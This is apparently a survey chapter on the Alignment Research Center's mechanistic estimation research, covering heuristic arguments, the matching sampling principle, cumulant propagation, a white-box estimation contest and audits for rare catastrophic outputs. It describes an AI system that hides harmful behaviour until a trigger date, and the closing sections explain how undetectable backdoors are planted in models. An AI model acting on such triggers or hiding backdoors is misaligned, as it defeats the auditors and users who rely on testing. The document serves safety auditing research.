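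### Independent until someone finds a reason

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default rule. If we have estimates for the averages of X and Y, and know nothing about how the two are related, we presume that

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

A heuristic argument starts from the default assumption that events are independent. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. The argument combines this default with ordinary deduction to produce an estimate, which anyone can revise by pointing out structure that the argument left out.

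The main example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is estimating the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs. But if x is an odd prime, then x+2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other known corrections lower the estimate, so the net increase is about 30 percent.

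The same first step fails for primes that differ by 1. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, but the step again gives N/ln²N pairs and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probability in a heuristic estimate covers only the chance variation that remains once independence is assumed, not the possibility that the argument overlooked something.

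Heuristic estimates for Fermat's last theorem can undergo both small and large revisions. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, treating the powers as randomly scattered gives a 2.8 percent chance of a solution. Checking a small case by hand lowers this to 2.3 percent, and allowing for solutions that are multiples of smaller ones lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two further corrections raise it to 2.2 percent.

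For n = 3, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen about 5 percent of the time if the estimate were right. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, mathematicians can show that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This lowers the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

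### How this differs from a proof and from a sample

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, which takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. The estimator has to combine the arguments because a new one can overturn an earlier one, whereas a single valid proof settles a question.

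A small case comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Take three fair coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the formula

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∧ x₃),

where ∧ means "and". Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16 for the whole formula. An argument that points out the x₂ in both brackets raises the estimate to 1/8. That is the exact answer, since the formula is true only when all three flips are.

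Correct arguments can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the original estimate was closer. Someone who selects correct arguments to mislead can make the estimate much worse, and Christiano and colleagues show that having two opponents take turns to supply arguments doesn't always fix this. A valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it, but an auditor who received a heuristic argument from a model's developer would need to know how the developer had chosen it.

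Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their candidate could return a negative estimate for the average of a square, despite a simple proof that squares are never negative. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes also requiring that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

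If a program returns 1 on a thousand random inputs, Christiano and colleagues consider that much more convincing than a heuristic argument that it nearly always returns 1, because sampling cannot overlook a key consideration. But sampling doesn't explain the result and can't measure tiny probabilities. Telling a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, whereas a heuristic argument could do it quickly for many programs.

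In an interview with Daniel Filan, Xu discusses a case in which an AI system checks the date each day and will turn against people from day 50. Its developers test it only up to day 40, so it passes every test. An explanation of these results based on the system's workings would have to include the fact that the date was always before day 50, which reveals the condition on which the good behaviour depends.

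### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. Suppose each condition holds for one prompt in a million drawn from D, and the auditor has understood enough of the model and the detector to conclude that the three are independent. Then

p ≈ 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Naive sampling would need about 10^18 prompts to produce a single catastrophe. ARC says its estimate would need roughly three million samples, or one million for each condition.

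Three million samples is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a careful auditor would want more. A one-in-a-million condition has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a million samples. If any of the three conditions never appears, the estimated product is zero, which would happen in about three quarters of attempts. Measuring each rate to within about 10 percent takes 100 million samples per condition, or 300 million in total, which is still only about a three-billionth of 10^18.

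Suppose instead that the three conditions always occur together, perhaps because they all respond to the same thing in the prompt. Each still has a rate of one in a million, but p is now also one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A billion answers would include about 1,000 catastrophes, whereas the estimate implied a one-in-a-billion chance of even one.

The three measured rates are the same in both cases. On their own they imply only that p is at most 10^−6, because three conditions can't all hold more often than any one of them does. The further reduction by a factor of a trillion, to 10^−18, comes entirely from the argument for independence.

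An auditor could look for coincidences by testing all three conditions on every sampled prompt. If the conditions always occur together, a sample of three million prompts has a 95 percent chance of including one that meets all three. But the sample would probably miss a weaker link that still makes the estimate far too low. Suppose a hidden trigger makes the conditions coincide on one prompt in 100 million, and they are otherwise independent. The same sample has only a 3 percent chance of including such a prompt, yet p is 10^−8, ten billion times the estimate.

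ARC uses "independent" to mean independent apart from small random variation that nobody could predict from the structure. For this estimate, that variation must be small compared with 10^−18, which is a demanding condition for a trained network.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC now calls estimates of this kind mechanistic, to distinguish them from estimates based on sampling. In earlier papers ARC called them heuristic, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses "deductive estimation" for much the same idea.

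A model reads an input of n bits and returns a number. A rough argument suggests that the average output is 0, but reveals nothing else about the model's structure. The estimator then runs the model on 100 inputs, and every one returns 1. A sampler would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

100/2ⁿ,

because it counts the 100 outputs it has seen and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others. With n = 20 there are about a million possible inputs, and the estimate is about 0.0001. If the model really does return 1 every time, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until it receives that explanation.

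This way of reasoning isn't biased towards either alarm or reassurance. If the rough argument had put p at one half, 300 harmless outputs would leave the mechanistic estimate almost unchanged, while the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on p from the same outputs is about 1 percent. An auditor should believe the bound and conclude that the rough argument missed something important.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer offered a working rule: never assume that the input-output behaviour "you haven't seen looks like the behavior you have seen". The rule covers parts of a model as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled prompts, a mechanistic estimate can't rely on the correlation holding for other prompts. Winer sees this as a defence against deceptive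 models, since good behaviour on the checked inputs isn't enough to produce a low estimate of risk.

By this standard, the estimate for the three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because the multiplication relies on structure but the three rates come from ordinary sampling. ARC suggests that understanding the structure of each condition could further reduce the sampling needed.

Winer's rule allows an estimator to choose at random which cases to check. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want its average over the numbers up to 2^30, which is about a billion. A sampler evaluates λ at m random numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from the assumptions that the values average zero and are unrelated. It can evaluate λ at the same m numbers, but it divides the total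 by 2^30, because under these assumptions the checked values give no information about the unchecked ones.

When m is one million, the sampler's typical error is about 0.001. If the values of λ behave like coin flips, the true average is about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is roughly 30 times as accurate. (The Riemann hypothesis implies that sums of λ grow little faster than the square root of the range, as sums of coin flips do.) This advantage comes from the two assumptions, and the estimate could be very inaccurate if they were false.

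A deterministic method isn't necessarily mechanistic either. Christiano and colleagues point out that a program could choose its test inputs by a fixed formula that looks random. It would give the same answer every time, but it would still infer the outputs on untested inputs from the outputs on tested ones.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with a similar amount of computation, provided it is given a good description of the model's structure. This description, called the advice and written π, need not make sense to a person. ARC expects it to be in a formal language, and perhaps as large and as hard to read as the network itself.

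Let M_θ(c, x) be the result of running a model with weights θ, with the detector attached, on a question c and a random input x. If the result is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, its average over x is the failure probability for question c. The estimator G receives the weights, the advice, the question and a budget equivalent to m runs of the model. (ARC writes the budget as 1/ε², where its ε is an error tolerance and has nothing to do with the bound on p.)

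According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has some advice, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, for which G meets three requirements at every budget m:

- It runs in time at most proportional to m runs of the model.
- Its squared error, averaged over random questions, is no larger than a sampler's:

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, m) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/m) · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

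- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error of a sampler that runs the model on m random inputs. In ARC's statement the inputs are random bits, but a generator that turns random bits into realistic inputs can count as part of the model.

ARC's case for the principle starts with a program that reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A rough argument estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Over 2^100 inputs, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so ARC reasons that something in the program's structure must cause it, and the advice can describe that structure.

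Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the program happens to return 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can run all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer. If the budget is 512 runs, G checks half the combinations and assumes an even split for the rest. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with the same budget. The modest gain in cases like this explains why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general.

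The hope is that heuristic estimators will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit. Auditing for rare harms depends on this, because an estimator can match sampling's error there without being informative. If a failure has probability p, estimating it from m sampled runs gives an expected squared error of p(1−p)/m. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/(m+1). With a budget of a million runs, always returning zero would therefore meet the error requirement for any failure probability below about one in a million.

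The belief that a large unexplained gap must have a cause is also unproved. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make one version of it precise enough to ask whether it is true. It considers logic circuits that compute a reversible function on strings of 3n bits, and in which no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If the outputs were random, about 2ⁿ of the 2^{2n} inputs ending in n zeros would give outputs that also do, so a circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence unless something in its design ruled them out. The conjecture is that every such circuit does have something in its design that rules them out.

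### Why the estimator must answer random questions

ARC's first version of the principle had no question c, which left an easy way to satisfy it without understanding the model. For one model and one quantity, the advice could state that p is 0.0003, and G could copy the number. The advice would be short, and G would be fast and perfectly accurate.

ARC therefore fixes the advice first and draws the question afterwards. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible questions, far too many for the advice to list the answers, so advice that helps with nearly all of them has to describe something general about how the model works. In an audit, c might specify the language, the subject and the kind of user, and x would supply the rest of the prompt.

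The error bound has to be an average over questions. ARC explains that c could encode an arbitrary computer program for the model to run. The advice was written before the question was drawn, so it contains no information about that program, and an accurate answer can't be expected in every case.

### Explaining a model while it trains

The basic principle is only that good advice exists, which is little help to an auditor who can't find it. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way to produce it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s), where s determines everything random in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. An explaining algorithm E uses the same seed to produce the advice E(s) in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The error bound is now an average over both seeds and questions.

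If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. How E would find useful advice for a real model is mostly an open problem. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

Neither version requires G to check that the advice is true. ARC defends this with the case of a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusual by chance. An explaining algorithm that tracked the search could record this fact but couldn't give a short proof of it, so G would have to accept it without proof. ARC considers a version with checkable advice, but checking would multiply the running time by the size of the network, a factor of billions for a large language model. An auditor would therefore have to trust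 the process that produced the advice, and a developer who tampered with that process could obtain almost any estimate.

### An average error and a single model

Hilton also describes the matching sampling principle as a conjecture, and the plan for using it depends on several more conjectures. Trained networks must have short enough explanations, the training process must reveal them, and an estimator that matches sampling everywhere must do far better on highly structured networks. Proofs exist for narrower problems. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that cumulant propagation can beat sampling on sufficiently wide networks with random weights, again with an error averaged over the weights.

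Even a proof of the full principle would not let an auditor state, with confidence 1−δ, that p is below some limit for a given model. The Clopper–Pearson bound works for any fixed model because the auditor draws the prompts at random. In the matching sampling principle, the questions are random and, in the "train and explain" version, so are the training seeds. But when an auditor receives a model, its seed is already fixed, and the auditor is asking one fixed question, how often the model will cause harm.

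Suppose that 1,000 seeds produce 1,000 models. For 999 of them, p is 1 percent, and the estimator gets it exactly right. The last model fails half the time, but the estimator puts its p at 1 percent too. The average squared error is about 0.00024, so the estimator passes, because the principle allows an average of about 0.00025 with a budget of 40 runs. An auditor who sent 40 random prompts to the last model would almost certainly see it fail.

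## Where estimates from the weights beat sampling and where they do not

Cumulant propagation summarises the distribution of the inputs as a list of numbers and calculates how each layer changes the list, without running the network on any input. The method dates from Christiano, Neyman and Xu's 2022 paper, and ARC has proved that it can beat sampling on wide random networks.

### What the list contains

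The numbers are cumulants, which describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a normal (Gaussian) distribution, whose cumulants are all zero from the third onwards.

Groups of variables have joint cumulants too. For two variables, the joint cumulant is the covariance,

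κ[X, Y] = E[XY] − E[X] · E[Y],

so the presumption of independence amounts to setting it to zero. Cumulant propagation calculates the covariances and applies the same kind of default further along, by ignoring most cumulants above some order K. The limit is necessary because the list grows very quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means and about 65,500 entries in its table of variances and covariances, but 16.8 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones.

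### One layer with small numbers

Take two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Their means are 0, their variances are 1, and every other cumulant is 0. The first layer's weights turn them into

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The step through the weights is exact. If m is the list of means, C the table of variances and covariances, and W the weight matrix, the new means are Wm and the new table is WCWᵀ. Transforming cumulants of order k takes k copies of W. Here z₁ and z₂ have means of 0, variances of 1 (for z₂, 0.36 + 0.64) and a covariance of 0.6.

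The layer then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Call the results a₁ and a₂. Because the inputs to the function are normal, standard formulas give each result a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. For the covariance, the algorithm rewrites ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to averages over a normal distribution. With ρ for the covariance of z₁ and z₂, this gives

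Cov(a₁, a₂) = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

For ρ = 0.6, the first term is 0.150 and the first two add up to 0.1786. The exact answer is 0.1796, so stopping after two terms underestimates it by about half a percent.

The larger loss comes at the next layer. Suppose a neuron there adds the two results, u = a₁ + a₂, and applies ReLU again. The mean of u is 0.798 and its variance is 1.04. With K = 2, the algorithm treats u as a normal variable with that mean and variance. Such a variable would be negative 22 percent of the time, and replacing those values with 0 would raise the mean to 0.924. But u is a sum of two numbers that can't be negative, so ReLU doesn't change it. The true mean is still 0.798, which makes the estimate 16 percent too high.

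The distribution of u is lopsided, with a third cumulant of 1.66. With K = 3 the algorithm can correct for this, which lowers the estimate to 0.863, still 8 percent too high. The remaining error comes from the fourth and higher cumulants.

### Why width helps

Two neurons are a hard case. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related terms, so its distribution is much closer to normal. The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. At n = 256, the covariance is about 0.06, and the second term of the series above is only 2 percent as large as the first.

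The series for a neuron's variance doesn't improve in this way, because a variable's correlation with itself is always 1. The sum of its first two terms is 3 percent too low at any width. Wu and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on wide random MLPs contains ARC's proof, therefore treat repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When K = 2, this gives exact variances for a normal input. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarises part of the next order.

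With these details, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/n^K as the networks got wider, as the theory predicted. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method could no longer match sampling on very wide networks.

### The proved gain and the tests at width 256

One run of a network takes about n² operations per layer, and a sampler needs about 1/ε² runs for a typical error of ε. (Here ε is an error tolerance, as in ARC's statement of the matching sampling principle.) For a fixed number of layers, sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of cumulant propagation does as well as this, up to a constant factor. A second version stores the highest-order cumulants as combinations of smaller tables and takes time proportional to

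n/ε²,

which is a factor of n faster.

The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to others. The faster version also requires an error tolerance ε with ε² at most about 1/n². The theorem bounds only the average error over random choices of the weights.

A factor of n doesn't mean a 256-fold gain at width 256, because the constants differ between the two methods and grow with depth. Wu and colleagues measured the gain on random ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With 2 hidden layers, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was usually between 10 and 100. The advantage held over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in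 some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

### Probabilities too small to sample

The gain was larger for rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3, an event that ranged from common to extremely rare across networks. Their K = 3 method used about as many operations as running the network 5,695 times.

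For probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, a sampler with that budget would typically be off by ten times the true value, while cumulant propagation was typically off by less than 30 percent. A sampler would need more than six million runs to match that. Cumulant propagation beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

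The rare-event methods tested on small language models fitted distributions to sampled activations, so their estimates depended on an assumed shape for the tail. The method here calculates the tail's shape from the weights. The result is still an approximation, but because the weights are random, its error shrinks in a known way as the network gets wider.

### Where the advantage runs out

Depth is the main limit. Sampling's accuracy depends on the number of runs, and a deeper network only makes each run cost more. In cumulant propagation, every layer starts from the approximate list that the last one produced, so errors accumulate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

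(L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. Doubling the depth would then multiply the limit by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4. At width 256 and 8 hidden layers, the method began to lose to sampling once K reached 4. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling when depth grows along with width, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

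The comparison also counts operations rather than seconds. ARC's program often takes longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, because a small share of its operations takes most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

Training causes a deeper problem because the algorithm tracks only the lowest-order departures from normal distributions, which are the important ones when weights are random. In a trained network, particular higher-order departures can matter much more, and the algorithm would discard them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the estimator would need advice on which ones to keep, updated at each training step.

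Wu and colleagues used the method to train an 8-neuron-wide network to imitate a random 16-neuron-wide one. The method's estimates change smoothly with the weights, which let them adjust the weights to reduce the estimated error directly. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the network being trained soon stopped being random.

### A contest between the two approaches

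In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to everyone through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, held with AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of each neuron under standard normal inputs. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

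The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and lower is better. A minimum multiplier, which the organisers later set at 0.1, prevents inaccurate programs from winning because they use very little compute. Above that minimum, a plain sampler gets about the same score whatever share of the budget it uses, because halving the number of samples doubles the error. In the two main phases, the full budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

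The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide with 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks of the same width with 32 layers for the first main phase. By the (L/n)^K estimate, the added depth should hurt cumulant propagation badly, and it did. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

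*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by a participant, surveys the methods that entrants published. One of the most successful families runs the network on about 66,000 inputs spread very evenly in all directions. Even the fully deterministic versions are not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

Team Puffi entered both kinds of method. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic entry based on Wu and colleagues' algorithm, with some fitted coefficients. Its error was 77 percent lower than that of the K = 3 method, according to jamesrahenry's survey, but still about eight times the error from the evenly spread inputs on the same networks. *Phase 1 write-up* describes a second cumulant entry, which adjusted the calculation to keep it stable over 32 layers. The table compares these entries on the public leaderboard.

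| Phase 1 entry | Method | Score (units of 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the final public leaderboard | Unpublished | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi, main entry | Evenly spread inputs, with a correction from the weights | 0.91 |
| Plain sampling, for comparison | Random inputs | 6.5 |
| *Phase 1 write-up* | Cumulant propagation | 10.0 |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Cumulant propagation | 16.5 |

Both cumulant entries did worse than plain sampling. But Team Puffi's main entry combines estimates from the weights with sampling. It calculates the average activations at the ninth layer from the weights, compares them with the averages in its sample, and uses the difference to correct the final answer. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 17.6 percent.

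The survey reports that one participant replaced the estimated means and covariances with their true values at every layer and calculated that the score would be 0.55 in the units of the table, which beats Team Puffi's main entry. No real entry could do this, since measuring the true values takes an enormous sample. But the result suggests that a normal approximation at each layer would do fairly well if it always started from accurate means and covariances, and that much of the error in deep networks comes from carrying earlier errors forward.

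Correcting only some of the numbers can make the answer worse. When the same participant supplied the true variances and changed nothing else, the answer became 8.5 times worse, because the errors in a tuned calculation partly cancel. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had warned that adding a correct argument can make a heuristic estimate less accurate, and here the harm can be measured.

jamesrahenry also measured how deep a network has to be before plain sampling overtakes a simple calculation from the weights that costs the same. The crossover came before 24 layers at width 64, and only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 size, 256 wide and 32 deep, the two methods were about equal. That comparison used a small budget, however. With the contest's much larger one, a sampler can reduce its error by drawing more inputs, while the simple calculation has no such use for the extra computation.

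The survey covers a small and unusual share of the field. Its original version, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites an entrant who examined 1,405 submissions and found that 864 scored better than the entrant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. The top entry on the public leaderboard is also unpublished. Its error was about a fifth of that from the evenly spread inputs. Another participant had proved, for a model of infinitely wide networks, that no fixed set of the same number of inputs with non-negative weights could improve on the evenly spread ones by more than 0.023 percent. The top entry must therefore do something else, such as adapting to each network, but jamesrahenry can't say whether it samples.

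### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the value in Wu and colleagues' four-layer test. If their conjecture about depth is right, the limit on the error for K = 3 fell by a factor of 512.

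*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, describes a cumulant method that ranked tenth among 139 entries on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The method scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better than plain sampling, which scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, about three times better than plain sampling.

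Wu and colleagues' K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size, so 504aldo had to compress it. Each layer's ReLU adds new third-order cumulants, which the algorithm must carry through all later layers. 504aldo's program stores the recent ones in full and compresses the older ones into a smaller shared table, since they become simpler as they pass through more layers. With other savings, the program used a quarter of the budget.

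Another improvement halved the score at almost no cost. 504aldo found that, after each layer, an important part of the fourth-order cumulants was nearly a fixed multiple of the covariances, so the program could recreate it from numbers it already had. Nobody has derived this rule. 504aldo measured the multiples on eight public networks and assumed that they would carry over to others, which makes the method only partly mechanistic. (Claude wrote all the code, and 504aldo chose the directions and checked the results.)

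The leaders had slightly lower errors using about 15 percent of the budget, but 504aldo did not know how they did it. The public scores are also provisional, because prizes depend on a rerun of each team's chosen program on new networks. The rerun penalises any method tuned too closely to the public networks.

The public scores show that whether estimates from the weights beat sampling depends heavily on the shape of the network. Published cumulant methods lost to plain sampling at a depth-to-width ratio of 1/8 and beat it by a factor of 200 at 1/64, though even at 1/64 the networks had random weights. The scores don't settle ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm.

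### A formal test that failed

ARC also hoped to prove that mechanistic estimates can always do slightly better than sampling. After m runs, a sampler's expected squared error is v/m, where v is the variance of one run. The sum of these errors over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on reaches about 7.5v after 1,000 runs and 14.4v after a million, and it grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its squared error to shrink a little faster than 1/m.

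The conjecture would have been useful because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. If mechanistic estimators always had a finite total, researchers could search for estimators with that property, and AI systems are much better at pursuing a formal target than an informal one.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that the conjecture fails. They had found estimators with a finite total for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up parts of a random structure. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Hilton and colleagues think the version that counts computing time is very likely false too.

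Even without the counterexample, a finite total would be an imperfect test, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass it without being mechanistic. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues treat the counterexample as weak evidence against the principle and stronger evidence against finding a simple formal substitute for it.

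### AlgZoo: trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Random networks have no learned behaviour to explain, so in January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. At the time, the largest one ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but had not fully explained it.

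Both of these networks try to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each:

h ← ReLU(Wh + wx),

where x is the new number, h is the list of hidden activations, and W and w are learned weights. After the last number, another weight matrix converts h into a score for each position. The 32-parameter network reads three numbers with four hidden neurons. The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons, which takes 16 weights for the input, 256 for the update and 160 for the scores.

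ARC has proposed surprise accounting as a way to judge how complete an explanation is. It adds how surprising the explanation itself is to how surprising the network's behaviour remains once the explanation is known, and a good explanation has a low total. Both are measured in bits, where an event with probability 2^−b counts as b bits.

For example, suppose a logic circuit with ten inputs returns 1 in all 1,024 cases. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 1,024 bits of surprise. But suppose the last gate combines a signal with its own opposite using "or", so the output has to be 1. If a randomly wired circuit would have this feature one time in 64, pointing it out takes 6 bits and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 6. An explanation that listed the 1,024 outputs would take 1,024 bits, so the total would not fall. A sample has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because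 it records some of the outputs without making the others any less surprising.

A direct way to test an explanation is to check whether it leads to a good estimate. ARC's challenge for the 432-parameter network is to estimate its accuracy from the weights, with no more error than sampling would have for the same amount of computation. A fair test has to average over many variants of the network, such as copies with noise added to the weights, to rule out stored answers.

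An estimate from the weights would save almost no computation here, because sampling already takes so little. If the network were right 95 percent of the time, testing it on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. That would take around 60 million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

ARC would still count matching sampling on the 432-parameter network as a breakthrough, because the obvious ways of calculating the answer work for a network with 32 parameters but not for one with 432. Each hidden neuron is either on or off after the network reads each number. The smaller network has 12 of these on/off states, so there are at most 4,096 combinations, and within each one the network is a linear function that a person or program can analyse. The larger network has 160 on/off states and up to 2^160 combinations,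 or about 10^48. Only a fraction of these can occur, but that is still too many for an estimator to go through one by one and match sampling. The estimator would need a shorter description of what the network had learned, and cumulant propagation can't provide one because it assumes that the weights are random.

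## From random networks to trained models, real data and hidden triggers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to collect the advice for a trained network during training. In the plan that ARC's Michael Winer set out in June 2026, a program monitors the training run, detects each new structure as it forms, and adds a description of it to the advice. Developers then train the model to lower the resulting estimate of p.

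The advice is meant to be updated as the model learns. Suppose the model learns that a new refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer, which no person knows. If the advice is updated with this fact at the same time, a plan to release the refrigerant should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe. Winer thinks, for a reason that comes from cryptography, that nobody could extract all such facts from the finished model.

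### Why the finished weights may not be enough

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell their scrambled versions apart. An auditor who received a model scrambled in this way would learn little from its weights beyond what they could learn by running it.

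In a related theoretical paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested. In their first construction, the model changes its answer if the application contains a hidden valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one application on which this model differs from one without the backdoor. The bank can test random applications and calculate a correct bound on p for its D, because valid signatures almost never occur by chance in applications drawn from D.

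Someone reading the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction removes that risk for one simple type of network. The firm runs the standard training algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and the training data.

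*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer chooses the random matrix in a way that lets them know a secret vector z. Adding z to any input gives a different input with almost the same output, so the trainer can make the network confuse two inputs it should distinguish. The tampered and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution over weights, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps to tell them apart. Honest networks of this kind also contain such vectors, so the trainer gains only the knowledge of one.

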